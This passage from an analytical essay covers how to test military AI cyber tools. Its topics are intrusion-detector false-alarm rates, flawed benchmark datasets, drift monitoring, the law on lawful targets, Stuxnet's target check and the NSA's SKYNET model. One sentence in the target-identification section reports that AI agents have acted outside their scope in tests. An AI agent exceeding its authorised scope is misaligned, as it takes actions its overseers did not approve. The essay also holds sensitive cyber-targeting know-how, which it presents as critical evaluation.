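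The gate enforces the list even if the list is wrong. If the adversary has reassigned a listed address to a clinic since the list was compiled, the gate will allow an attack on the clinic, and the proof will still be valid. The list also doesn't limit effects on systems outside it. An action against a permitted router can cut off a water utility that depends on it, as in Anderson's example.

I think this objection is right about the guarantee but doesn't defeat the proposal.

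A lawyer or an intelligence analyst can find a mistake in a list of forty addresses by reading it, but can't find a mistake spread over a million parameters that way. Short expiry dates also help, because they force someone to check again before the facts have had long to change. The gate can't supply the knowledge needed to compile the list. A defender can inspect a server directly to confirm that it belongs on the protected list, but an attacker has to rely on intelligence about somebody else's network.

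The gate is also weaker on offence. A defender runs it on his own hardware, but an agent working inside an adversary's network with little contact with its operators has to run it on machines the adversary controls. If an administrator there sets the clock back a week, for whatever reason, that may extend the authorisation by a week.

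## Validating threat detection

Commanders have to rely on tests to learn whether a detector will find the intruders on a particular network, because no proof can establish this. A test has to estimate both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is more likely to determine whether the detector is usable, although officials tend to quote the detection rate.

### How rare false alarms have to be

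The detector on the example network flags 90 hostile sessions a day and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 0.9%. This surprises people because they judge a test by its error rates and forget that what it looks for is rare, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the point to intrusion detectors and concluded that the false-alarm rate is their limiting factor.

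Beznosov (2012) reproduces the calculation in the lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a site with a million log records a day, two intrusions that leave ten records each, and one security officer. The base rate is 2 in 100,000, twice that of the example network. If the detector catches every hostile record and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, its precision is 66%. If it catches 70% of the hostile records at the same false-alarm rate, precision only drops to 58%. But if it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, precision is about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson thought that most operators would already have lost faith in a system whose alarms were wrong half the time.

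On the example network, half the alarms are right when true and false alarms are equally common, that is, when *d* × *b* = *f* × (1 − *b*). Solving for the false-alarm rate gives

*f* = (*d* × *b*) / (1 − *b*) = (0.9 × 0.00001) / 0.99999 ≈ 0.000009,

or nine in a million. That is about a hundred and eleven times lower than the detector's actual rate of 0.1%, and it would still produce 90 false alarms a day. A precision of 90% would require a rate of one in a million.

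Real networks are larger, and Modern War Institute's *Advantage Defense* puts the Pentagon's at billions of events a day. If a billion events still included only 100 hostile ones, the permitted false-alarm rate would fall to nine in a hundred million. That rate depends on the ratio of hostile to harmless events, and hostile events would probably increase too, though outsiders cannot say by how much. Axelsson therefore recommended comparing the number of false alarms with the expected number of intrusions, because false alarms look few as a percentage of harmless events, however much work they create.

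The same arithmetic makes the absence of an alarm look more reassuring than it is. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.9999% of the sessions the example detector passes are harmless, but the figure would be 99.999% for a detector that never flags anything.

Detection can still be feasible if it is done in stages. If a second classifier examines the 10,090 alerts, it starts from a base rate of 0.9% instead of 0.001%. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would pass on 81 hostile sessions and about 100 harmless ones, for a precision of 45%. But this assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. The harmless sessions that the first classifier flagged are unusual, and the second may well flag them too, so the tester has to measure the pair together.

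### Testing for nine in a million

If a detector raises no false alarms in a test of *n* independent harmless sessions, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is at most about 3/*n*. This is known as the rule of three. It holds because a detector with a false-alarm rate of *f* gets through *n* such sessions without a false alarm with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, or approximately *e*^(−*fn*), which is 5% when *fn* is about 3. Confirming a rate of at most nine in a million with 95% confidence therefore takes 3/0.000009, or about 333,000, harmless sessions without a false alarm.

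The example network carries that many sessions in 48 minutes. Labelling also takes little work, because a tester counting false alarms on live traffic only has to investigate the alarms. The other sessions don't need labels, since nearly all of them are harmless and the few exceptions barely change the total.

A test that allows no errors will often fail good detectors, though. A detector with half the permitted false-alarm rate would average 1.5 false alarms in 333,000 sessions and pass only about 22% of the time. A longer test that allows up to ten false alarms in 1.9 million sessions supports the same bound, and the same detector would pass it about three times in four.

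Sessions are not independent. A laptop that checks for updates every few minutes produces a hundred nearly identical sessions, and a detector that passes one will probably pass them all. They therefore provide much less information than a hundred unrelated sessions. As a rough guide, if sessions come in groups of *m* and the correlation within a group is ρ, the tester needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many sessions as independent sessions would require. For groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 50.5 and raises the requirement from 333,000 sessions to 16.8 million, or about 40 hours of traffic.

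Even 40 hours may be too short, because the correlation extends over time. Traffic from a Tuesday and Wednesday contains no monthly software update, no end-of-year accounts and no field exercise in which a brigade connects equipment stored since spring. Any of these could trigger thousands of alarms from a single cause. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) argues that researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as true ones. That seems right, partly because a tester who traces a thousand false alarms to one cause learns that they count as one independent mistake.

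### Panoptic Junction's success rate

Everything the public knows about the Army's published performance figure for Panoptic Junction comes from officials' statements. DefenseScoop's *Cybercom seeing successes with Panoptic Junction artificial intelligence capability* reports that a series of assessments began in April 2024 and that Cyber Command's executive director described successes but gave no numbers. In November 2024 Barrett told DefenseScoop that the prototype had detected malicious traffic effectively and that the coming pilot would work on reducing false positives, among other things. Roman gave the figure as 87% in July 2025, and FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) repeated it in August. A year later Pugh said only that the tool does "a really good job", as quoted in AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. In October 2026 he put the success rate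 at roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA, which was relaying a report in National Defense.

None of these accounts gives a false-alarm rate, describes the test set or defines success, and no other public source seems to do so either. Without the false-alarm rate, the 87% is compatible with almost any precision. If it is a detection rate per session, then on the example network it would mean the following:

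| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | about 10 | 90% |

A tool in the bottom row would be excellent, and one in the top row would be useless as a source of alerts. The Army presumably knows which row its tool is in, since false alarms are easier to measure. It has a decent reason to keep detection rates for particular attacks secret, because intruders could use them to choose a method, but it's harder to see how an overall false-alarm rate would help them.

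The number of attacks in the test also matters. If Panoptic Junction caught 87 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 79% to 92%. If it caught 20 out of 23, which also rounds to 87%, the interval runs from 68% to 96%. The rise from 87% to "roughly 90" may not reflect a real improvement. Chance alone often produces a three-point gap when each test has fewer than about 870 attacks, and Pugh may have rounded the old number.

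The 87% figure is not clearly defined. Barrett said that the missed detections were either failed attacks or arguably benign behaviour, which leaves open what the 13% consists of. If the testers had removed all such cases before counting, the same run would have scored 100%. If they counted them all as misses, some of the "attacks" in the test set were harmless, so its ground truth was wrong. It is also unclear whether 87% is a share of sessions, intrusions or alerts.

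Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, describe how a buyer can go wrong by asking for an accuracy percentage. In one of their invented cases about radar that detects small drones, a military buys a system because it meets a threshold of 85% accuracy. The manufacturer trained it only on data from clear weather, an employee adjusted the data to reach the threshold, and the firm refuses to reveal its research design, citing trade secrets. The system then fails in a hailstorm. Janssens and Middeldorp want suppliers to register the research design in advance, including later updates. For a network detector, this would mean fixing the attacks, the traffic, the threshold and the rule for counting a success before anyone runs it. Registration would complement the Pentagon's requirement for withheld test data. It lets a buyer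 see what the supplier left out, though it can't make the chosen data representative.

### The DARPA evaluations

Researchers learned much of what they know about the flaws of test data from an early, serious attempt to create it. In 1998 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare intrusion detectors. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that they considered recording a real network, but this would have exposed private information, and live attacks could have damaged the network. Removing the sensitive material from recordings proved too difficult, so they simulated the network of a small Air Force base.

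Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing copies of real websites and logging in to remote machines. A few computers emulated thousands of others. The team launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types, some of which had taken a month to prepare. Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labeled, then had to find the attacks in two weeks of unlabeled traffic. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected 63% to 93% of attacks of familiar types, depending on the category. They missed roughly half of the new attacks that gave an outsider access to a machine or disabled a service.

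The evaluation was better designed than many later ones because it was blind, included attacks absent from the training data, and measured false alarms. It also popularised the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. A buyer can use the curve to see how much the detection rate would fall with each reduction in false alarms.

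McHugh made the most thorough criticism in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, published in late 2000. False alarms come from background traffic, but McHugh found no evidence that Lincoln Laboratory had checked whether its artificial traffic caused as many as real traffic does. Real networks are full of harmless garbage, such as malformed packets and storms of messages from badly written software. The published descriptions of the artificial traffic do not mention any.

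Traffic was also surprisingly light. On four days that McHugh examined, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, compared with about 500 in a single university building with about 100 workstations. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, ten a day on the artificial base would become about a hundred or more in that building. Lippmann and colleagues themselves considered a detector that raises hundreds of false alarms a day almost unusable.

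The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. Scans are by far the most common hostile activity on real networks, but the data contained only 64 probes and 114 attempts by a local user to gain full control of a machine. The average detection rate on this data therefore doesn't predict the average in the field. According to McHugh, the sponsor still wanted a single number for comparing systems. Most of the attacks also targeted a few machines, so a developer could have reduced false alarms by ignoring all the others, though McHugh didn't accuse anyone of doing this.

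Some of these problems remained in the 1999 evaluation, and researchers later found a worse one. Every internet packet carries a counter called the time to live, which falls by one at each router. *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) reported that certain values of this counter appeared only in hostile traffic, presumably because the attacks came from different physical machines than the background traffic. A detector could have scored well by reading the counter but would have been worthless on any other network.

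A fair defence of the exercise is that it was meant to compare research systems and help their builders improve them, not to predict how any of them would perform at a real base. But comparisons can be wrong too. McHugh quotes an early speech-recognition researcher who found that switching to a different set of recordings changed the outcome, until the sets became much larger.

DARPA (2024) announced that in October 2024 it tested new threat-detection tools with Army Cyber Command and the Army's programme office for defensive cyber operations. People from the command and from industry deployed the tools together in an operational test environment. This addresses a weakness of the 1998 design, in which the developers ran their own systems on recorded data.

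### Outside the closed world

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning had succeeded at recommending products and recognising handwriting but was rarely used in operational intrusion detection. They argued that learning works best when a system has seen many examples of everything it must recognise. A program that reads handwritten digits works in a closed world, because every input is one of ten digits. A detector that learns only ordinary traffic has to treat everything unfamiliar as hostile, even though new and harmless activity appears constantly on a real network.

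In *Anomaly detection betrayed us, so we gave it a new job*, Gelman and Bergeron (2025) say that searching for unusual computer commands often produces so many false positives that it is expensive and inefficient. They used the unusual but harmless commands to improve a classifier instead. Both work for the security vendor Sophos, so their evidence is not independent, but vendors don't usually advertise that a popular technique works poorly.

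Sommer and Paxson also regarded the DARPA data as too old for any new study. Many researchers replaced it with CIC-IDS2017, for which a Canadian institute recorded five days of simulated office traffic and scheduled attacks. Software groups the packets into sessions, called flows, and computes the features that a classifier uses. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen found faults at every stage. The software ended a flow at the first request to close the connection, so the last few packets became a separate flow. The labels also counted some failed attempts that delivered no attack data as successful attacks.

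In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset: the CICIDS2017 Case Study*, Engelen and colleagues (2021) rebuilt or relabeled more than 20% of the traffic in CICIDS2017, a public dataset used to test intrusion detectors. Classifiers then performed significantly better, so the errors had made some detectors look worse than they were. In *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances It Makes*, Lanvin and colleagues (2022) found, among other faults, duplicated packets and attacks that were not labeled as hostile. When a detector correctly flagged one of those attacks, the result was counted as a false alarm.

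Label errors like this limit what a dataset can measure. Suppose one in 10,000 sessions labeled harmless is really hostile. A perfect detector would flag all of those sessions and score 100 false alarms per million, while the example network can tolerate only nine. Evaluators could not use such a dataset to show that a detector is good enough without investigating each disputed alarm, as they would on live traffic.

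Investigation doesn't always show whether activity was malicious. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of intruders' techniques. MITRE's *Ambiguous Techniques* (2026) warns that many of these techniques, especially those that use a victim's own administrative tools, leave traces indistinguishable from benign activity. It recommends using context and scoring log sources by how well they separate malicious from benign activity. Testers may therefore be unable to label such activity from recorded traffic alone. The easiest way to get reliable labels for these attacks is to stage them, because the people staging them know what they did, but the attacks are then limited to what those people thought of.

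A detector that does well on one dataset may fail on another. In *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024) trained four classifiers on four datasets, two of which were corrected versions of the other two. Scores were nearly perfect when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but mostly no better than chance when they came from different ones, except on a few attacks. The ordinary detector in the verification study by Flood and colleagues had the same weakness.

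In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten recurring errors and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias, where the data don't represent the real population, affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, where a model learns from information it wouldn't have in practice, affected 73%. Ignoring the base rate was another of the ten errors. In one of their experiments, a simple rule based on the number of packets beat a neural-network detector on recordings of a well-known botnet attack.

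All of these are civilian studies, apart from DARPA's evaluations, and a military test could avoid every one of these errors. Military testers have the great advantage of access to the network that the detector will defend. No public source shows whether the testers of Panoptic Junction used that access.

### Language models and investigations

Armed forces are now giving language models some of the work that analysts do after an alarm, and researchers have built benchmarks to test how well they do it. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), from Microsoft, gives a model access to 57 tables of security logs from a simulated company that suffered eight multi-stage attacks. The model must search the tables to answer 589 questions, such as which account an intruder used. The best model in the original study scored 0.368 out of 1. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests whether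 models can interpret reports on malware and on known attackers. It found that reasoning at length before answering helped models less on these tasks than it does in mathematics and programming.

Models have improved enormously since 2025, so these scores are probably a poor guide to what a current model can do. The design of the benchmarks is a more lasting problem. Nearly every question concerns a real attack, so a model that assumes there has been one is usually right. Most of the alerts that reach an analyst are false, so a benchmark for triaging them would consist mostly of harmless cases. It would count how often the model reports an intruder who isn't there and how often it dismisses a real one, which is easy to do after a long run of false alarms.

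### Training on the future

Most researchers used to train a classifier on a random part of their data and test it on the rest. This is harmless if the data doesn't change over time. But if attackers write a new tool in March and modify it in April, a random split may put the April version in the training data and the March version in the test data. The classifier then scores for recognising the March version after learning from the April one, which it could never do in use.

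*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi et al., 2019) proposed three rules to prevent biased test results. Every training example must be older than every test example. The hostile and harmless examples must come from the same period, or the classifier may learn to tell old from new. The share of hostile examples in the test data must be realistic.

The researchers applied these rules to Android malware classifiers, for which earlier papers had reported F1 scores as high as 0.99. They trained three classifiers on the first year of a three-year set of 129,000 apps and tested them on the following 24 months. Over those months, two of the classifiers averaged F1 scores of around 0.6 and the third around 0.3. This rate of decline is specific to phone apps in those years, and network traffic may drift faster or slower, but any organization that keeps dated records can run the same test.

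A force can estimate how long a detector will last by training a version on data up to January and scoring it separately on each later month. The time before performance falls below the requirement is an estimate of how long the next version will last, though attackers may not change their methods at a steady rate. In the 2026 experiment on zero-day generalisation, every detector did worse on unseen attack families than on altered known ones, which suggests that a new family can cause a sudden fall in performance where the monthly averages had shown a slow one.

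### Noticing that a detector has got worse

After a detector enters service, its owners need a way to notice drift. The easiest is to compare its inputs, such as session lengths, ports and the share of encrypted traffic, with those in the test data. This requires no labels, so a program can do it every hour. However, the comparison also flags harmless changes, such as a new video-conferencing tool, and misses an intruder who behaves like ordinary users.

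Monitoring the volume of alerts can reveal a rise in false alarms but not in missed detections. A fivefold rise in the false-alarm rate would show up the same day. But suppose a system faces 100 threats and raises 10,000 false alarms a day, and its detection rate falls from 90% to 60%. The daily total would drop by only 30, from 10,090 to 10,060. Even if alerts were independent, the total would typically vary by about 100 from day to day, so nobody would notice the drop.

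The owners could instead check the sessions the detector passed. On an average day it passes ten hostile sessions among 9,989,910, so an analyst picking at random would have to examine about a million sessions to find one, which would take more than 83,000 hours at five minutes each. Examining sessions that scored just below the threshold is far more efficient, but it can't find attacks that the classifier gave a low score.

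Analysts can label most alerts as correct or false within hours or days, which gives a current estimate of precision. A missed intrusion may be discovered only months later, by a victim elsewhere or an intelligence agency, or never. A detector can therefore have an excellent record for a year because nobody has found out what it missed. The best remedy is probably to plant attacks regularly and count how many the detector flags. If it used to flag 27 of 30 and now flags 18, its owners learn within a day that something has changed.

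The delay also distorts retraining. If new labels come only from alerts that analysts have checked, the next version learns a lot about false alarms but nothing about the intrusions that the last version missed. It may then raise fewer alerts and miss more intrusions, yet precision, the only metric available quickly, would improve. The training data should therefore include planted attacks and intrusions discovered late, but it must exclude the planted attacks used to measure the detection rate.

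### Testing again after retraining

The simplest approach is to retrain the detector on a schedule, and owners can use the monthly test described above to help choose the interval. They can also set minimum levels in advance, for example for precision or the share of planted attacks caught, and retrain when the detector falls below them. Either way, they have to decide how much of the testing to repeat on the new model.

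Repeating the full validation after every update would be safe but slow, and a detector that waits three months for approval may be out of date by then. A reasonable compromise would be to run the new version alongside the old one for a week or two, without letting the new one act, and investigate the sessions on which they disagree, which takes much less work than checking every session. The owners would also test both versions on the planted attacks and on recent data from after the training period. A change in the features, the type of model or the network should still lead to a full validation, because the old evidence is then of very little use for judging the new system.

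Threshold changes also need attention, even though the model stays the same. The Griffin solicitation requires that administrators be able to set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds that determine which responses are allowed, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*. This is a sensible feature, but a test at one threshold doesn't measure the error rates at another. Testers would have to measure error rates across the whole range that administrators may use, or the accreditation would have to restrict administrators to the tested part.

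Eubank said in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that the Army already retrains its cyber agents when daily human checks find a problem. The article doesn't mention any test that agents must pass after retraining. A daily check can find errors in the previous day's work, but it can't show that retraining caused no new errors in tasks the agent didn't do that day.

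Frequent retraining also makes a passing test result less reliable. A detector with an error rate of exactly nine in a million passes the zero-error test of 333,000 sessions 5% of the time. If the owners try twenty such versions, each on fresh sessions, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If they reuse the same sessions, the developers gradually learn which ones cause trouble and adjust the model to them. The owners should therefore record every attempt, including failures, and keep one set of recent data that nobody touches until they have chosen a version.

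## Validating target identification

An attacker can rarely inspect his target, and the claim he needs to check is also more complicated than a defender's. "This server is a lawful target of this operation" combines four judgements:

- identity, or what the system is,
- control, or who operates it now,
- legal status, or whether it is a military objective, and
- authorisation, or whether this operation's orders cover it.

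Suppose a program identifies a server correctly 99 times in 100 but is right about who controls it only 80 times in 100. It picks somebody else's machine in a fifth of cases, yet its vendor can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy at identifying servers. A tester therefore has to score each judgement separately, and the available ground truth varies a great deal from one judgement to another.

| Judgement | Evidence | Ground truth | What a test can score |
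|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Open ports, software versions, traffic, configuration files | Available on a cyber range and on one's own networks | Error rate for each type of system |
| Control | Registration records, logins, intercepted messages, informants | Rare, mostly from seizures, defectors and trials | Error rate in staged cases and the few settled ones |
| Legal status | All of the above, plus the attacker's plan and the expected civilian harm | None that a sensor could record | Accuracy of the underlying facts, and agreement among lawyers |
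| Authorisation | Orders, target list, expiry date | Available from whoever issued the orders | Wrong permissions and wrong refusals |

Identity is the easiest to test on a large scale, because a force can check the program's answers against inventories of its own networks. The tester should first hide most of each network from the program. An attacker who has reached three machines sees very little of the rest, so error rates measured with a full view would be too low. Error rates measured on friendly networks, like an intrusion detector's scores, also might not carry over to other networks.

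To test whether a system correctly identifies who controls a server, testers can have one team take over another team's servers on a cyber range, an isolated network built for testing. They can also use real cases in which a court or a defector eventually established who was in control, but these cases overrepresent careless operators, who get caught more often than careful ones.

Authorisation has the best ground truth because the officers who wrote the orders can explain what they meant. The tester writes cases just inside and just outside the orders, such as an action five minutes after they expire. If the officers disagree about a case, the orders are ambiguous, and retraining the software can't fix that. Agents have acted outside their scope in tests, so the tester also has to check what the software does after it judges a case correctly.

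### What makes a system a military objective

The principle of distinction limits attacks on objects to military objectives. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, defines these as objects that make an effective contribution to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The principle of proportionality forbids attacking even a military objective if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.

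The treaty requires attackers to do everything feasible before a strike to verify that the target is a military objective, and a speculative advantage isn't enough to make it one. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), a legal analysis by Anne-Marie Buzatu, applies this duty to Iranian strikes on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The public record doesn't establish that these buildings were in military use. If the attackers lacked sufficient information to conclude that the buildings were in military use or intended for it, the law required them to treat the buildings as civilian.

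Lawyers haven't settled how some of these rules apply to computers. *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists operations that disable a system without physical damage, and the protection of civilian data, among the issues that need closer examination. A report by Biggio and Kastelic (2026) for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is about divergent interpretations of the law. According to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-affiliated centre in Tallinn, even operations that fall short of an "attack" may target only military objectives. The dispute over what counts as an attack therefore matters less for validating target identification.

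Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* examines doubt about whether a target is protected. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Until 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual rejected any such legal presumption, for persons or objects, and asked commanders to decide in good faith on the information they had. The revised manual tells them to presume protected status unless the available information indicates a military objective. Neither version gives a probability, so a developer who makes a program propose targets above a score of 0.9 is choosing a number that the law doesn't supply.

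### Three hard cases

Suppose an adversary's cyber unit has taken over a hospital's mail server and uses it to relay commands to malware elsewhere. A model that reports "hospital server" identifies the machine correctly, while one that reports "enemy relay" is only partly right about who controls it, because the hospital still runs its mail there. The ICRC maintains that the duty to respect and protect medical services applies in cyberspace. Medical facilities can lose their protection if someone uses them for acts harmful to the enemy, but normally only after a warning has gone unheeded. It is unclear how this rule applies when the hospital doesn't know about the intruder. The defender may be able to avoid the problem by blocking the relay's traffic at the edge of its own network. A test that accepted "enemy relay" as the whole answer would reward a model for proposing to shut the server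 down.

The second machine belongs to a cloud provider and runs virtual machines for forty customers, including an army logistics unit, a payroll firm and a chain of pharmacies. The army's use may make the host a military objective, but disabling it would also stop thirty-nine civilian services, all of which count in the proportionality assessment. Disabling the host might achieve little, because the provider could restart the army's virtual machine elsewhere within minutes. CCDCOE cites this kind of redundancy as one reason the definition of a military objective is hard to apply to shared infrastructure. The program should identify the smallest unit that the operation can act on separately, and a tester should record an error if it identifies the host when it could have identified the army's virtual machine.

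Even that answer is not certain. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* treats it as an open question whether data in a shared data centre can itself be a lawful objective, and asks whether feasible precautions would require physically separate civilian and military data centres. Geneva Academy (2025) found that technology companies have at times served belligerents without knowing the risks to their own customers. The pharmacies probably don't know who shares their host, and the attacker can't rely on the provider to warn him that the pharmacies use it.

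In the third case, an address pointed to a command server when lawyers approved the target list in March, but by May the internet provider had reassigned it to a school. Of the four judgements, only the one about authorisation still holds. A sensible program would require new evidence that the address still points to the command server, such as a check that the machine there presents the same encryption key as in March.

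Testers can use archived scans to measure how fast lists go stale, by checking how many addresses still present the same key after a week or a month. Suppose 1% of addresses like these change hands each week. After eight weeks, the chance that an entry is stale is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. On a list of forty addresses, about three will probably be wrong. If the addresses change hands independently, the chance that all forty are still right is 4%.

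### What Stuxnet checked

The target check inside Stuxnet concerned identity alone. Analysts at the security company Symantec reconstructed it from the worm's code in Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, last revised in February 2011. Stuxnet looked for Windows computers with the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. The part of its code that actually worked altered a controller only if

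- the controller was a Siemens 6ES7-315-2,
- its configuration included a particular communications module, and
- that configuration listed at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of motors, of two specific types, one apparently made in Tehran and the other in Finland.

Even then, the planted code did not change the converters' frequency until it had monitored them for about 13 days and had enough readings to show that they were operating between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then set the frequency to 1,410 hertz. About 27 days later, it lowered the frequency to 2 hertz and brought it back up to 1,064 hertz.

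The limits on the worm's own spread were much looser. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after three infections, but Symantec still counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries by late September 2010, about 60% of them in Iran. The count covered only machines that could reach the worm's control servers. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The infected machines belonged to 1,800 network domains.

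The attackers may have considered Stuxnet's wide spread necessary to reach computers that never go online. Still, Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* describes an earlier version that spread only through project files for the Siemens software. The target check restricted the sabotage, but the operation still put hostile code on some 40,000 computers outside Iran. Testers of such an operation have to check whether the authorisation covers every machine the software enters, as well as every machine it damages.

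The advantage of an explicit rule is that a reviewer can go through it line by line. She can ask whether a water plant might also have 33 such converters, since Symantec lists water systems among their uses, and she can test the boundary by trying 32 converters and then 33. Careful reading and a few test cases establish how the rule treats every possible configuration. Symantec's analysts did this without the source code. The rule did not address who owned the plant, whether sabotage was lawful or whether anyone had withdrawn the authorisation, so people had to settle those matters separately.

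A learned classifier of industrial plants would have no such conditions for testers to read, so they would have to sample its behaviour. By the rule of three, it takes about 300,000 independent examples without an error to show that the classifier wrongly matches at most one plant in 100,000. No force is likely to have that many configuration files. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) makes a similar comparison for lethal weapons. It describes older radar-seeking weapons as predictable because their tracking functions are simple, whereas a model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert.

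Explicit rules require very detailed knowledge of the target. Symantec inferred, for example, that Stuxnet's developers needed the plant's design documents and a replica of its equipment. The main attraction of a learned model for an attacker is that it can be used to guess at targets without such knowledge. However, an attacker who lacks that knowledge will also miss many of the model's mistakes.

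### SKYNET

No armed force seems to have published error rates for target identification on computer networks. The best public record of a learned model doing something similar concerns SKYNET, an NSA programme that searched mobile-phone records for couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders. Like target identification in cyber operations, it had few confirmed examples and a very large population in which most answers were impossible to check.

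NSA's *SKYNET*, a leaked set of top-secret slides, describes an experiment in identifying couriers from phone data. The analysts had the phones of seven known couriers and about 55 million other phones that had appeared in Pakistan and never left the region. They described each phone by 80 features of its use and movements. They trained a model on six of the couriers and 100,000 random phones, then checked how highly it ranked the seventh courier. They repeated this, leaving out each courier in turn. They assumed that the random phones belonged to innocent people.

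An early version measured how closely a phone resembled the average courier. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, did far better. The analysts then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping phones with "interesting" travel patterns. For each version, they set the threshold so that the model missed half of the known couriers. The false-alarm rates below come from the slides. The other columns follow from those rates and two guesses at how many couriers there were among the 55 million phones.

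| Version | False-alarm rate | False alarms in 55 million phones | Precision with 100 couriers | Precision with 1,000 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 11 million | 0.0005% | 0.005% |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Random forest with extra examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 1.1% | 10% |

These figures are less certain than they appear. A rate of 0.008% is about eight phones in a test of 100,000, which is consistent with about 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms across the whole population. The detection rate is based on seven people. If the model caught four of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 90%. The extra examples may also introduce circularity, because the analysts selected them partly by their travel patterns and the model then learned to recognise people by how they travel.

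The slides also report that, of the 500 highest-scoring phones among the full 55 million, 21 were already under surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. But surveillance only shows that somebody found the owner interesting. The complete copy in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) includes a slide on the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. It probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, whom the slide lists as working for Al Jazeera and as a member of al-Qaeda. He has denied being a member. A reporter who interviews militants may well travel like a courier, and if the database was wrong about him, the model's score could easily have been mistaken for confirmation.

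In 2016 Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that there were too few known terrorists to train or test such a model. He also said that the assessment would be worthless if the NSA had tested the model on its training records, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reported. His point about numbers is sound. His second criticism doesn't fit the slides very well, because the analysts held out each courier in turn. But the seven couriers came from one organisation and resembled each other, so finding one after training on the other six is weak evidence that the model would find someone unconnected to them. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) made a fairer criticism, that the NSA didn't appear to have tested the system on new data.

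The headline's implication is doubtful, too. Martin Robbins of The Guardian questioned whether, and how, anyone used SKYNET's output to choose targets. Just Security thought it unlikely that the NSA's model selected targets alone, and much more likely that it was one source among several. Another set of slides, summarised in the ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), lists "analytic triage" as a separate process alongside the automated analysis, so people probably reviewed the results. The results in the June 2012 slides are marked as preliminary. The figure of 99,000 is the number of innocent people who would score above one threshold, not the number who were attacked or even investigated.

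These replies are a reasonable defence of how the NSA may have used the model, but they don't improve its measured performance. If analysts looked only at the top 500, the relevant number is the precision among those 500. According to the slides, 21 of those phones were already under surveillance, but the status of most of the other 479 is unknown.

### Attribution and planted evidence

Attribution means working out who carried out an attack, and it is often part of judging who controls a system. It is unusually hard to validate because the attacker can plant evidence to mislead the tester.

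In February 2018, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. Microsoft's programming tools leave a block of data called the Rich header in programs, which records the tools that built them. The security company Kaspersky found that the header in one component exactly matched one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. A classifier that relied on Rich headers would therefore have attributed the attack to North Korea with high confidence. Kaspersky's analysts then found that the header was inconsistent with the code around it, so somebody had forged it. In 2020, American prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack.

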